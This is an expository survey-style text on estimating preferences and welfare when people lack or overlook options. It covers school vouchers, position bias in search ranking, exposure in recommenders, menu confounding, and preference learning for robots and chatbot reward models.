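In *Estimating Welfare Effects in a Nonparametric Choice Model*, Kamat and Norris (2025) studied 1,816 students from low-income families in Washington, DC, who applied for private school vouchers worth up to $7,500. A lottery decided who got one. Of the students with vouchers, 70% went to a private school in the programme, compared with 8% of those without. Kamat and Norris measured the benefit of a voucher by how much parents would be willing to pay for it, without assuming a particular shape for demand.

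If every family could afford every school, the average benefit was between $362 and $5,239. The researchers then allowed each family to have a hidden limit on what it could pay. They also assumed that no family would pay more than $100,000 for any of these schools, around five times the average income in the sample, even if it had the money. This widened the range to between $362 and $69,465. The upper figure is close to 70% of $100,000 because everyone who used a voucher might have been choosing a school they previously couldn't afford.

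The upper figure therefore depends mostly on the assumed maximum that families would pay. If they would pay at most 50% more than they can afford, the benefit net of the government's costs is no more than $11,548. If they would never pay more than they can afford, the affordability limits don't change the range.

The lower figure is more useful because it holds whether or not some schools were unaffordable, and it exceeds the estimated cost to the government of $113 per voucher. That cost is low because most recipients would otherwise have gone to government schools, and many chose cheap private ones. Standard logit models put the benefit at only about a quarter of the voucher's value, and allowing for unaffordable schools hardly changed that estimate. The shape of demand assumed in these models ruled out much larger benefits that were also consistent with the data.

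To narrow the range, an analyst needs a way to tell who cannot pay. Arcidiacono, Muralidharan and Singleton (2024), in *Experimentally Validating Welfare Evaluation of School Vouchers*, assumed that a household's assets affect what it can pay for a school but not, other things being equal, which school it wants. They applied this assumption to an experiment in 180 Indian villages, half of which were randomly chosen for a voucher programme, and estimated that about a quarter of households with few assets could not afford any private school in their village.

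They fitted their models to the villages without vouchers and published their predictions before looking at data from the others. These are the results for families that had applied for a voucher:

| | Attend private school |
|---|---|
| Villages without vouchers | 27% |
| Voucher winners, predicted if everyone can pay | 55% |
| Voucher winners, predicted if some cannot pay | 65% |
| Voucher winners, actual | 85% |

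Accounting for schools that families could not afford made the prediction more accurate, but still not accurate enough. Applicants who lost the lottery still had to pay for private school, yet they attended one nearly 50% more often than similar applicants in villages without vouchers. Partly from this, the researchers concluded that the programme had prompted families to look at private schools. They also found signs that cheap schools, which received more for a voucher student than they normally charged, used some of the difference to attract lottery winners.

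When the researchers added both effects to the model, they found that the effort of searching explained some of what had looked like inability to pay. Inability to pay still mattered, but a family that has never looked at private schools may need information more than a voucher.

### Untried options and the effort of comparing

The woman in the first example values A at $10, which could be what she expects or what she finds after using it. If she expects $10 but finds that A is worth only $3, hearing about it has left her $3 worse off, because she gave up B. Her first purchase shows only what she expected. With shampoo, the analyst can check whether she goes back to B. This check is rarely possible with schools, because few families can try several in turn.

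Measuring welfare from school choices also requires deciding whose opinion counts. Kamat and Norris use parents' willingness to pay, but acknowledge that it may not reflect what is good for the child, since parents can be badly informed or have different aims. The official evaluation of the Washington programme found that vouchers improved students' chances of graduating and parents' satisfaction, but found no conclusive evidence of an effect on achievement. Parents may have valued things that tests do not measure, such as safety, or expected too much, and their willingness to pay would be the same in either case.

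In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without modelling people's mistakes. Roughly, one option counts as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) notes that a requirement this strict can leave some options unranked. That would happen if the woman bought B before she heard of A and bought A afterwards, with both on the shelf throughout. The paper uses a model in which attention depends on price, and shows that price variation then reveals welfare when people choose between two options. This result is reliable only if the model of attention is accurate. One reason to give more weight to the woman's later choice is that she knew about both products when she made it. For the same reason, her opinion after trying A is better evidence than her opinion before.

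The effort of comparing options also reduces welfare. If comparing A with B takes the woman $1 worth of effort, her gain from hearing about A falls from $4 to $3. People who make the comparison and keep B lose $1. If a letter makes 100 people compare the products and 20 of them switch, gaining $4 each, the total gain of $80 is less than the $100 of effort. The smart-default simulation for Medicare Part D includes a similar deduction.

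But the analyst should deduct only effort that people actually make. Arcidiacono and colleagues model search as the effort families make to find out how well a school would suit their child. As with car insurance, part of the estimated effort may really be a false belief that the options are all alike. If a leaflet corrects that belief, families do not have to make that part of the effort, and deducting it would understate what the leaflet is worth to them.

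## How do search engines and recommenders correct for what users never saw?

A search engine's logs show which results appeared on the page and which ones people clicked, but not how far down anyone read. Nobody may have wanted an unclicked result near the bottom, or nobody may have seen it. Engineers who train rankings on clicks usually start from the examination model:

P(click) = P(user examines that position) × P(user wants the item)

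A search engine can model the probability of a click as the probability that a user examines the result, which depends only on its position, multiplied by the result's appeal, which is the probability that a user who examines it clicks. Suppose everyone examines rank 1 and 20% click on result A there, while 20% examine rank 5 and 8% of all users click on result B there. A's appeal is 0.2 and B's is 0.08/0.2, or 0.4. B is twice as appealing as A, although it gets fewer than half as many clicks.

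This is the same two-stage choice-set model. Users choose separately whether to click each result, and the chance that they consider a result depends on its position. Position is therefore the consideration shifter, provided that moving an item does not change how much people want it. That condition fails if users trust the search engine and take a high rank as a sign of quality.

### Making rare clicks count for more

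*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) describes inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each click as 1 divided by the probability that a user examines the position where it happened. Suppose 1,000 people search, and all of them examine rank 1 but only a fifth examine rank 5. A's 200 clicks at rank 1 count once each, while B's 80 clicks at rank 5 count five times each, making 400. B's clicks get more weight because for every user who saw B and clicked, about four others would have clicked if they had seen it.

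Joachims and colleagues compare possible rankings by adding up the ranks at which each would place the results that people want, so a lower total is better. With weighted clicks, the current order scores 200 × 1 + 400 × 5, or 2,200. Swapping A and B would score 200 × 5 + 400 × 1, or 1,400, so the engine should swap them. With unweighted clicks, the totals are 600 and 1,080, and the engine would keep the worse order. Unclicked results add nothing to either total, so there is no need to work out whether users rejected or missed them.

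The disadvantage is that a few heavily weighted clicks can determine the estimate. If the engine showed B 1,000 times, the standard error of its estimated appeal would be about 0.015 at rank 1 and 0.043 at rank 5. At a position that only 1% of users examine, B would get about four clicks, each counting as 100, and the standard error would be 0.2. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this. With a cap of 10, the standard error at that position falls to 0.02, but the estimated appeal averages 0.04 instead of 0.4.

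In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a ranker trained on unweighted clicks stopped improving as the data grew, while one trained on weighted clicks approached the quality of a ranker trained on complete human ratings. With little data, the unweighted version did better unless the researchers capped the weights. The simulated users followed the same examination model that the correction assumes. In a live test on a search engine for scientific articles, the method also beat the engine's hand-made ranking.

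### Estimating how many users examine each position

The most reliable way to estimate how often users examine each rank is to move results at random. If A gets clicks from 20% of users at rank 1 and 4% when the engine swaps it to rank 5, users examine rank 5 a fifth as often as rank 1. Joachims and colleagues did this for a week, swapping the top result with one at a random rank down to 21. Swaps measure only how often users examine one rank relative to another. If only 80% of users examine rank 1, A's appeal is 0.25 rather than 0.2 and B's is 0.5 rather than 0.4, but B is still twice as appealing, so the engine would rank them in the same order.

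Random swaps make results worse for some users, so engineers also look for past changes in the ranking. For example, a company testing a new ranking algorithm may have shown the same result for the same query at two different ranks. Such a change works like a random swap if it had nothing to do with what users wanted at the time. But if a shop moves umbrellas up the page when it rains, some of the extra clicks are due to the rain rather than the higher rank.

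A third approach estimates examination and appeal together from ordinary clicks. One version uses the EM algorithm, as in the study of vending machines, to work out how likely it is that users saw each unclicked result:

P(seen, given no click) = e × (1 − a) / (1 − e × a)

Here e is the examination probability and a is the appeal. For B at rank 5, this is 0.2 × 0.6/0.92, or 13%. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a related method that uses the current estimates of appeal to correct the estimates of examination, and vice versa. Many companies use a two-tower model, in which one neural network scores the item and another scores its position. The model adds the two scores to predict clicks during training, but ranks items by the item score alone.

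*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that earlier methods treat all clicks as coming from one average user. Suppose half of users read the whole page and half read only the top result. If 20% of the first group and 60% of the second would want the item at rank 5, then 40% of all users would want it. But only 10% click on it, and dividing by the average examination probability of 50% gives an estimate of 20%. Estimating examination separately for each user would not fully solve this, because the second group never sees rank 5 and so never clicks on items there, whether or not it would want them.

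### Users who read down the page and stop

In the cascade model, users read from the top, click on the first result they want and leave. Whether they reach rank 5 depends on what is above it. If each of the first four results has an appeal of 0.2, 41% of users get that far (0.8 multiplied by itself four times), compared with 6% if each has an appeal of 0.5. A click at rank 3 shows that the user saw the first two results and didn't want them, but it is no evidence about whether they would have wanted the fourth.

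When users skip the first two results and click the third, a search engine can learn that people prefer the third to the first two. However, such comparisons always favor a lower-ranked result over a higher-ranked one, and Joachims and colleagues note that rankers trained on them tend to reverse the existing order.

The strict version of the model also allows only one click per search. In a large sample of searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, 47% of sessions had at least one click and 13% had two or more, so more than a quarter of the sessions with a click had more than one. The examination model is probably too simple as well, because it treats rank 5 the same on every page. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) therefore lets the chance of a click depend on the quality of the whole list as well as on position.

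### Hotels in random order

*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) uses an experiment at Expedia, the travel website, to measure the effect of a hotel's position in search results when position is unrelated to quality. Expedia randomly assigned users to see hotels either in its usual order or in a random order. The data cover 166,036 hotel searches from 2012 and 2013, about a third of which used the random order.

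When hotels were listed in random order, users were about 6 percentage points more likely to click on a hotel in the first five positions than on a similar one below position 20. Position made no detectable difference to whether they booked after clicking. About 7% of clicks in the sample led to a booking, and the estimated difference in this rate between the top five positions and those below 20 was 0.01 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.28. This supports using position as a consideration shifter, since it changed which hotels people looked at but apparently not how much they liked them. The result is not conclusive, because people who scroll a long way down may be keener to book, which could hide a small effect of position on liking.

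In Expedia's usual order, clicks on higher-ranked hotels were also more likely to lead to a booking. Without the randomly ordered results for comparison, an analyst might have concluded that a high position makes people like a hotel more, when Expedia was putting better hotels at the top.

Ursu also tested whether users click less on lower hotels because they expect them to be worse. Expedia often filled the fifth position with an advertisement for an unnamed hotel at a discount. This pushed the fifth hotel down to position 6 without changing its rank among the hotels, yet its chance of a click fell by about 2 percentage points. The fall suggests the effort of reading down the page matters, although some users may have clicked on the advertisement instead, and the data do not show whether they did.

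The 2018 version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average effect of position at $1.92, compared with $2.64 in the 2016 version. Earlier estimates made without random rankings were as high as $35. But Expedia released only searches with at least one click and included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking, so the results may not apply to people who looked at the list and left.

### Tests on Baidu's search logs

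The early ranking papers relied heavily on simulated clicks. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) used real clicks from a dataset of 1.2 billion Baidu searches. They trained language models to rank results, with and without correcting for position, and checked the rankings against experts' ratings for about 7,000 queries. The scores below are higher when results the experts rated relevant appear nearer the top. A random order scored about 6.7.

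| What the model learns from | No correction | Weighted clicks | Examination and appeal estimated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| The whole list of results | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

Only one of the four corrections helped, and the best model used no correction. In smaller models that used ready-made descriptions of each result, corrections made little difference and sometimes made the rankings worse. A standard formula based on how often the query's words appear in a document ranked results better than any of these models.

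Yet position clearly affected clicks. Four ways of estimating examination gave similar answers, and the corrected models predicted clicks better. The experts may have valued different things from the users, so a ranking could suit users better and still score worse on the experts' ratings. The test was also hard because only 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data, and many of the rated results were probably much less relevant than anything on Baidu's first page. The study is therefore strong evidence that gains in simulations do not carry over automatically, but weaker evidence that correcting for position is useless.

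Later work on the same data has made modest progress. *RewardRank* (2025), which learns from whether a user clicked on anything in the list, scored 8.42, compared with 8.23 for an uncorrected method from the 2024 study.

### When position and appeal cannot be separated

If the engine always shows A at rank 1 and B at rank 5, an 8% click rate for B has many possible explanations. Perhaps 20% of users examine rank 5 and B's appeal, the chance that someone who examines it clicks, is 0.4, or 80% examine it and B's appeal is 0.1. More searches with the same ranking would not distinguish between these explanations.

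Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, work out what two-tower models need to tell these explanations apart. One solution is for some results to change position. If one result appears at ranks 1 and 2 and another at ranks 2 and 3, the analyst can compare all three positions. But if results only move within the top five or within the next five, she can't compare positions in one group with positions in the other.

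The other solution is to compare similar results at different positions. Two nearly identical articles at ranks 1 and 5 can be treated as one article that moved, as long as small differences between articles do not greatly change their appeal. In simulations, this recovered the effect of position even when no result ever changed position. But the more details the model uses to describe each result, the harder it is to find two that are nearly identical.

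An outside estimate of appeal would also help. If we knew that B's appeal was 0.4, the 8% click rate would imply that 20% of users examined it. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) explores using language models to estimate appeal, since they can judge how well a document matches a query. The Baidu results are a reason for caution, because a disagreement between the model and users about what is relevant can look like an effect of position.

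Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, instead estimate a range of plausible values for each examination probability and appeal. When many values fit the clicks equally well, a range shows uncertainty that a single number would leave out. They acknowledge, however, that in theory their method fits best when each range shrinks to a point, so a range's width is only a rough guide to the estimate's uncertainty.

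### When the old ranking was already good

Suppose an engine puts results with an appeal of 0.4 at rank 1 and results with an appeal of 0.1 at rank 5, which half of users examine. The click rates are 40% and 5%. An analyst who attributes the whole gap to position will conclude that only an eighth of users examine rank 5. She then counts each click there eight times instead of twice and estimates an appeal of 0.4, the same as at rank 1. A new ranking based on her estimates would lose the old one's correct ordering of these results.

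Engineers sometimes base weights on click rates. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) did this for Baidu, with an adjustable setting for the size of the weights, and counted a click at rank 10 as 2.51 times a click at rank 1. Some of that difference may arise because the top results were better.

Researchers had noticed that two-tower models perform worse when they are trained on clicks from better rankings. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke show that a good old ranking does no harm in itself if the model describes users correctly and the positions are comparable. Problems arise when the model's mistakes are related to position. In one simulation, the old ranker used 136 facts about each result, and the new model had only 100 of them. Because the new model lacked some of the information that made the top results good, it misjudged the effect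 of position. The error was smaller when the old ranker sometimes shuffled the results.

One proposed correction gives more weight to results that appeared in unusual positions, to mimic data in which every result appeared equally often at every rank. This reduced the error in simulations, but it cannot work if the old ranker never varied its order.

In *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2025) borrow a method from econometrics. They first predict each item's old rank from its recorded characteristics. The difference between the actual and predicted rank reflects other influences, such as noise in the old ranker. They then include this difference, along with the item's characteristics, in their model of clicks. They report better rankings than existing methods on benchmark and industrial data. But unlike random swaps,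 the method depends on the old ranker being more erratic for some kinds of item, such as new products, than for others, and on further statistical conditions.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) deals with a ranker that never varied. It predicts what would happen after a click under a new ranking by reweighting the clicks made under the old one. The method requires that a purchase after a click depends on the product and not on its rank, as Ursu found for hotels. It also requires good estimates of how the new ranking would change each item's chance of a click, but a fixed ranking provides little evidence about that.

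### Items that a recommender never showed

A film service may have thousands of films that a user has never come across. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) gives each pair of user and film a hidden variable for whether the user knows about it. If she does, her choice depends on her tastes, which the model estimates from what she and other people have watched. The algorithm alternates between estimating tastes and estimating exposure. It can also use other information, such as location when recommending restaurants.

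*Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (2023) uses the earlier formula for unclicked results, but with a separate exposure probability for each user and item. If a user has a 10% chance of having come across a film and a 50% chance of wanting it, a missing click means there is only about a 5% chance that she saw and rejected it. With a 90% chance of having come across it, that figure rises to 82%. The model can therefore treat a missing click as dislike when the film is famous, but infer almost nothing when it is obscure.

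The same reasoning applies to library books. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) argues that unused ebooks in large academic collections are often ones that readers never encountered, so a library that cancels them for lack of use may be misjudging demand.

Exposure is harder to estimate in recommenders than in search, because there may be no list of positions. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes a common shortcut: assuming that exposure rises with an item's popularity according to a fixed formula. But an item may be popular because people like it. The shortcut would then overestimate the item's exposure and give its clicks too little weight. The analyst above made the opposite error, giving too much weight to clicks at rank 5 by underestimating their exposure.

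Exposure may also depend on things the service does not record, such as users' intentions and finances (*PUID*, 2026). An app that shows expensive restaurants mainly to people who can afford them creates the same problem as the travel agent with the luxury hotel. Some methods set a limit on how far such hidden factors could distort the exposure probabilities, then train the recommender to perform well under any distortion within that limit. How well this protects against hidden factors depends on choosing a good limit, which cannot be determined from clicks alone.

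Recommenders can also use discrete-choice models, which compare the item a user picks only with the others on the list she was given. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) cites earlier evidence that this reduces the advantage of items the system had recommended often. An earlier proof that it removes this bias assumed that the model described users' choices correctly. Users must also have looked at the whole list, or the model will still treat some items they never saw as rejected.

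## What can AI preference learners take from these methods, and what data do they need?

Preference learners are AI systems that estimate what people want from their choices, clicks or comparisons. Some recommenders learn from clicks, and other systems learn from purchases or from demonstrations in which a person shows a robot how to do a task. These systems record what the person did, but often not what else she could have done. Chatbot developers usually show someone two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then know which options the person had, but the comparison doesn't tell them anything about answers the chatbot never generated.

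### When a robot assumes the wrong options

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

To see how much such mistakes matter, the researchers simulated a robot learning to cross a grid with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her choice set. The robot used a logit formula to infer how much she cared about avoiding lava and finishing quickly, given the routes it assumed she was choosing from. The researchers measured regret, the reward the robot lost by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.

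| Robot's list, compared with the person's | Did the person have the best route on either list? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her routes | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds routes she did not have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds routes she did not have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The errors in the first three rows did little harm on average, because the person would have demonstrated the same route from either list. The robot was therefore right to infer that she preferred that route to the ones it had wrongly added.

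In the last row, the robot can learn the opposite of what a person prefers. Suppose she has only two routes, one crossing four squares of lava and the other five, and she picks the one with four. If the robot's list leaves out the five-square route and adds several shorter routes with less lava, her choice is the worst on the list. The robot then infers that she likes lava and long journeys.

The average of 2.059 is imprecise because it comes from 24 simulated cases with a standard deviation of 6.4, which gives a standard error of about 1.3. The median regret was zero for every type of error. The experiment shows that this error can be severe, but not how often it would be.

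Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list so that it is less likely to leave out routes the person had. But this treats the person as having considered every option on the list, the same assumption that misled the robot about the peanuts. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and did not reach the goal. The robot's list included that route, and regret was 0.666. A long list makes the robot less likely to get someone's preferences backwards, but it is safe only if the person would have made the same choice from the whole list.

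The robot could also try to learn which options were missing. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, look for paths that would have earned more reward than the demonstrated ones, and treat them as possibly infeasible. This method recovered hidden constraints in three simulated environments. With real people, it would require a good estimate of what they want, since someone may avoid a feasible path because she dislikes it.

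### Why a recorded menu is not enough

Many platforms record exactly which options they showed each user. Preference learners could use these records to identify the options each user had, but they would still need to account for how those options were chosen, because platforms often select them to suit people's tastes.

Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a delivery app with two restaurants. A sells sushi and B sells pizza, and half of users prefer each. A third restaurant, C, then joins the app, selling high-end sushi that nobody orders online. The app shows C to 90% of sushi lovers but only 10% of pizza lovers. Of every 100 users, these are the numbers who see each menu and order from each restaurant:

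| Menu | Order from A | Order from B | Order from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 45 | – |
| A, B and C | 45 | 5 | 0 |

A gets 10% of orders from people who see two restaurants and 90% from people who also see a third, C. Seeing C changed nobody's ranking; the two groups ranked the restaurants differently to begin with. A preference learner that missed this might infer that C makes A look good by comparison, and that showing C to everyone would greatly increase A's sales. Wang proves that menus chosen in this way can produce any pattern of choices, even if every user has a fixed ranking and always picks the best option on the menu.

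The counts in the table still show that between 45% and 50% of users would choose A if everyone saw all three restaurants. Of the 100 users, 45 chose A with all three on the menu, and 50 chose B when they could have had A. The other five chose A without seeing C, so they might have preferred C. If everyone saw only A and B, exactly 50% would choose A, so adding C cannot raise A's share.

In general, for any option and any menu:

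- the lowest possible share is the proportion of all users who chose the option from a menu that included everything on this one
- the highest possible share is 100% minus the proportion who chose something else on this menu when the option was available

The calculation requires data on how often the app used each menu. Suppose only 2% of users saw all three restaurants, and A still got 10% of orders from the short menu and 90% from the long one. If everyone saw the long menu, A's share of orders would then be between 1.8% and 11.6%. A learner that kept only the 10% and 90% figures could not distinguish these two situations.

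The ranges can also be too wide to be useful. In the original example, C's share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, because half of users never saw C, and all or none of them might have ordered from it if they had.

### Comparing several cities

Wang shows that data from several markets can give exact answers. Suppose the same app operates in two cities with different tastes. Let g_A be the probability that the app shows the two-restaurant menu to someone who would choose A from it, and g_B the same for B. In the first city, 5% of all users see this menu and choose A, and 45% see it and choose B. Dividing each figure by its probability gives the proportion of all users who would choose that restaurant, and the two proportions must add up to 1:

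0.05/g_A + 0.45/g_B = 1

In the second city the figures are 6% and 36%, so

0.06/g_A + 0.36/g_B = 1

The only solution is g_A = 10% and g_B = 90%, so A's true share of this menu is 50% in the first city and 60% in the second.

This works only if the app uses the same rule in every city and the rule depends only on what each person would choose from the menu. There must also be at least as many cities as options on the menu, so a page of 20 hotels would need at least 20 cities. Tastes must differ sufficiently between those cities. Many recommenders change their menus in response to earlier choices, and Wang leaves that case to future work.

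### Using data about the users

In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson instead use information about the people choosing. If the analyst knows each user's order history, she can weight each choice by the inverse of the probability that someone with that history would see that menu, much as search engines weight clicks. Among users who saw all three restaurants, the 45 sushi lovers each count 1/0.9 times and the five pizza lovers each count 1/0.1 times. Each group then counts as 50 people, so A's share is exactly 50%.

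The weights work only if the analyst knows everything about users that affected both their menus and their tastes. If the app also based menus on who had lingered over photographs of expensive sushi, the five pizza lovers who saw C may not have been typical pizza lovers. Every kind of user must also have some chance of seeing every menu. Alternatively, the analyst can include users' characteristics in the model of taste. She then doesn't need to know how the app chose the menus, but the characteristics have to capture how people's tastes differ, which is usually harder.

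Tomlinson and colleagues applied the weights to Expedia hotel searches, using details such as the number of adults and children in each party. High prices put people off much less in the weighted estimates. This is probably because Expedia shows people hotels that already suit them, so they can pick the cheapest, whereas price would matter less in a random list. But the researchers had no choices from random lists to check this against, and the size of a party can't capture everything Expedia knew.

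They also studied surveys of how San Francisco residents travelled to work and the shops. At first, the presence of one mode seemed to change how much people liked another. Once the model included travellers' characteristics, these effects were no longer statistically significant. The people who prepared the data had used some of those characteristics to decide which modes each traveller could use, for example counting walking as an option only for journeys of less than four miles.

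A company's own engineers are best placed to use this method, because they can find out what information the recommender used. An outside researcher may have to accept Wang's ranges. Both methods assume that people considered everything on the menu, so neither solves the problem of the unnoticed peanuts.

### When people compare two answers

Developers typically train a chatbot's reward model, which scores its answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the standard formula for these choices is a logit with two options. If developers record each pair, they know which options people were shown, but three problems remain.

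The answers people compare may be too alike. If both are long and formal, the choice between them can't show that someone would have preferred a short, chatty one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that this similarity makes it hard to learn from existing datasets how people's preferences differ. It proposes prompting the model for deliberately different answers. People starting a conversation saw three such answers and one ordinary one. This gives people a wider range of options, but the model may still not produce the best answer.

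Pairwise choices can also fail to show which tastes go together. Suppose answers X and Y are detailed and Z is brief. Half of people want detail, the other half want brevity, and nobody cares about the difference between X and Y. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, just as it would if people picked at random. But if people see all three answers, Z gets 50% and X and Y get 25% each, whereas random picking would give each answer a third. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, for a standard random-utility model, such patterns cannot be learned from pairwise choices but can be learned from choices among three options.

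The third problem is that people may overlook something important in an answer they have read. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models each choice as

log-odds of choosing the first answer = default + attention × difference in value

where the default is a tendency to choose one answer for some other reason, such as its position or format. Suppose one answer contains a subtle mistake and the other is better by 2 units. Careful readers would choose the better answer 88% of the time. If people notice only a tenth of the difference, they will choose it 55% of the time, exactly as careful readers would if the answers differed by only 0.2. More votes of the same kind can't separate these explanations. Even finding out which answer is better takes about 100 times as many votes when attention is a tenth as strong.

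Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. Giving each model a single score could not explain the winning margins, even allowing for chance. Uneven attention could cause this, but so could differences in what voters like. A separate study of visual comparisons found that response times gave information about the size of a difference that single choices did not. Developers could easily record response times, though a slow response might mean that someone was distracted.

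A preference learner can also direct people's attention. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a robot that asks people to compare options on the features their earlier teaching left unclear, and explains what to look for. In simulations with few questions, choosing the questions this way improved results by up to 30.8%. In a user study, the questions and the explanations each helped, and the combination worked better than either alone. The explanation is a kind of consideration shifter, so its wording must not persuade people that a feature ought to matter.

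### What each kind of data can separate

The table lists data that a preference learner could collect, with the main assumption that remains in each case.

| Data | What it helps to separate | What the analyst still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Menu logs, with how often each menu appeared | Tastes from the effect of who saw which menu, usually only within a range | People considered everything on the menu |
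| Randomised menus | Tastes from the system's targeting | People considered everything on the menu and could get it |
| Changes in availability | Which options people switch to when one is missing | The change was unrelated to taste and did not alter attention to other options |
| Consideration shifters, such as a random position on the page | Overlooking an option from disliking it | The shifter did not affect how much people liked the option |
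| Repeated choices by the same person | Differences in choice sets from differences in taste | Her choice set stayed the same, and her lasting tastes do not explain the pattern |
| Reports of awareness or refusal | Not knowing about an option, being unable to get it, and rejecting it | People remember accurately and do not just report what they like |

Companies can randomise menus more easily than most economists because they control what users see. But randomising a menu does not remove the limits users face outside the app. If a job site shows a random vacancy to someone who can't afford childcare, her decision not to apply is weak evidence of how much she would like the job. The site would need to ask why she didn't apply, or see whether she applies when childcare becomes available. A consideration shifter also usually has to be combined with something that shifts taste, as in the study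 of dialysis clinics.

### How limited options shape later recommendations

Mistakes about which options people had can become self-confirming when a system uses its estimates to decide what to offer next. Suppose households in two districts have the same tastes, and 60% of them would choose fresh meals over instant ones if they could get both. In the north, every household can get both. In the south, shops deliver fresh meals to only a third of households, so only 20% of households buy them. A shopping app that assumes every household considered both will estimate that southern households prefer instant meals by four to one. It then lists instant meals first in the south and fresh meals first in the north.

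Next, suppose that shops start delivering fresh meals everywhere, but half of households look only at the first item on the app. In the north, the app lists fresh meals first. Half of households see nothing else and 60% of the rest choose fresh meals, so 80% now buy them. In the south, the app lists instant meals first, so half of households never see the fresh meals and only 30% buy them. The new data seem to confirm that the south prefers instant meals, so the app keeps them at the top.

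Correcting for position would now show that southern and northern households have the same tastes. It would not have helped before, when most southern households couldn't get fresh meals, no matter where the meals appeared on the page. If the app had stopped listing fresh meals in the south altogether, there would be no southern purchases of them to correct.

The same could happen to the borrower who accepts an expensive loan because she expects other lenders to refuse her. An assistant that treats her choice as a preference would suggest other expensive lenders. With data on refusals, it could look for a cheaper lender likely to accept her.

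*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour, behaviour becomes training data, and disadvantaged groups get worse and worse recommendations. It suggests showing more varied content when a user's preferences are uncertain. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates a loop in which users sometimes pick from the recommended list and otherwise choose for themselves. These independent choices can reveal demand for items that the system doesn't recommend. There is much less direct evidence of how often real systems mistake a lack of options for a preference, since measuring this requires data on what people could get outside the system.

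### Recent systems that model exposure

Some recent models allow for limited exposure or consideration, but most of the evidence comes from simulations or past data. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* presents a model that learns the shape of the hidden part of utility instead of assuming a logit. In tests on artificial data, it recovered users' preferences more reliably than models that assumed the wrong shape.

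*Consideration Circuits* (2026) introduces a model with one or more consideration stages before the final choice. Engineers can train it like a neural network or attach it to an existing one. On data from Trivago, a hotel-search site, the best neural network predicted choices slightly better than a 503-parameter version of the model, but had 74 times as many parameters. This result is encouraging for prediction, but it does not show that the model's stages match what users considered.

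Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues provide the strongest evidence in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which studies two million Netflix users and about 7,000 films and series. In their model, recommending a title adds a bonus to its utility. They assume that when users and titles are indistinguishable in the recommender's data, any remaining differences in what it recommends are unrelated to taste. To check the model, they ran an experiment that randomly changed how often users saw recommendations from different categories. The model's predictions of what people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results.

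The researchers then found that users who had been recommended a title were much more likely to watch it than average users who had not. About 51% of this gap arose because the first group was more likely to watch the title even without the recommendation. Another 42% arose because the recommendation affected them more than it would have affected an average user, and the remaining 7% was the effect it would have had on an average user. A learner that attributed the whole gap to taste would therefore be wrong about nearly half of it.

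Recommending a title makes people notice it and suggests that it might be good, and the bonus combines these two effects. Partly for this reason, Zielnicki and colleagues avoid precise claims about how much recommendations benefit users. The bonus also shares a weakness with the penalties in transport models, because a strong enough taste for a title can outweigh the lack of a bonus even if the user has never heard of the title.

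Their estimates also suggest how much viewing Netflix would lose by collecting better data. Replacing every recommendation with a random one would reduce viewing by about 16%, so doing this for 1% of users would reduce total viewing by roughly 0.16%. The resulting data would show how people choose when the menu does not depend on their tastes, but not how they would choose among films that Netflix does not have.
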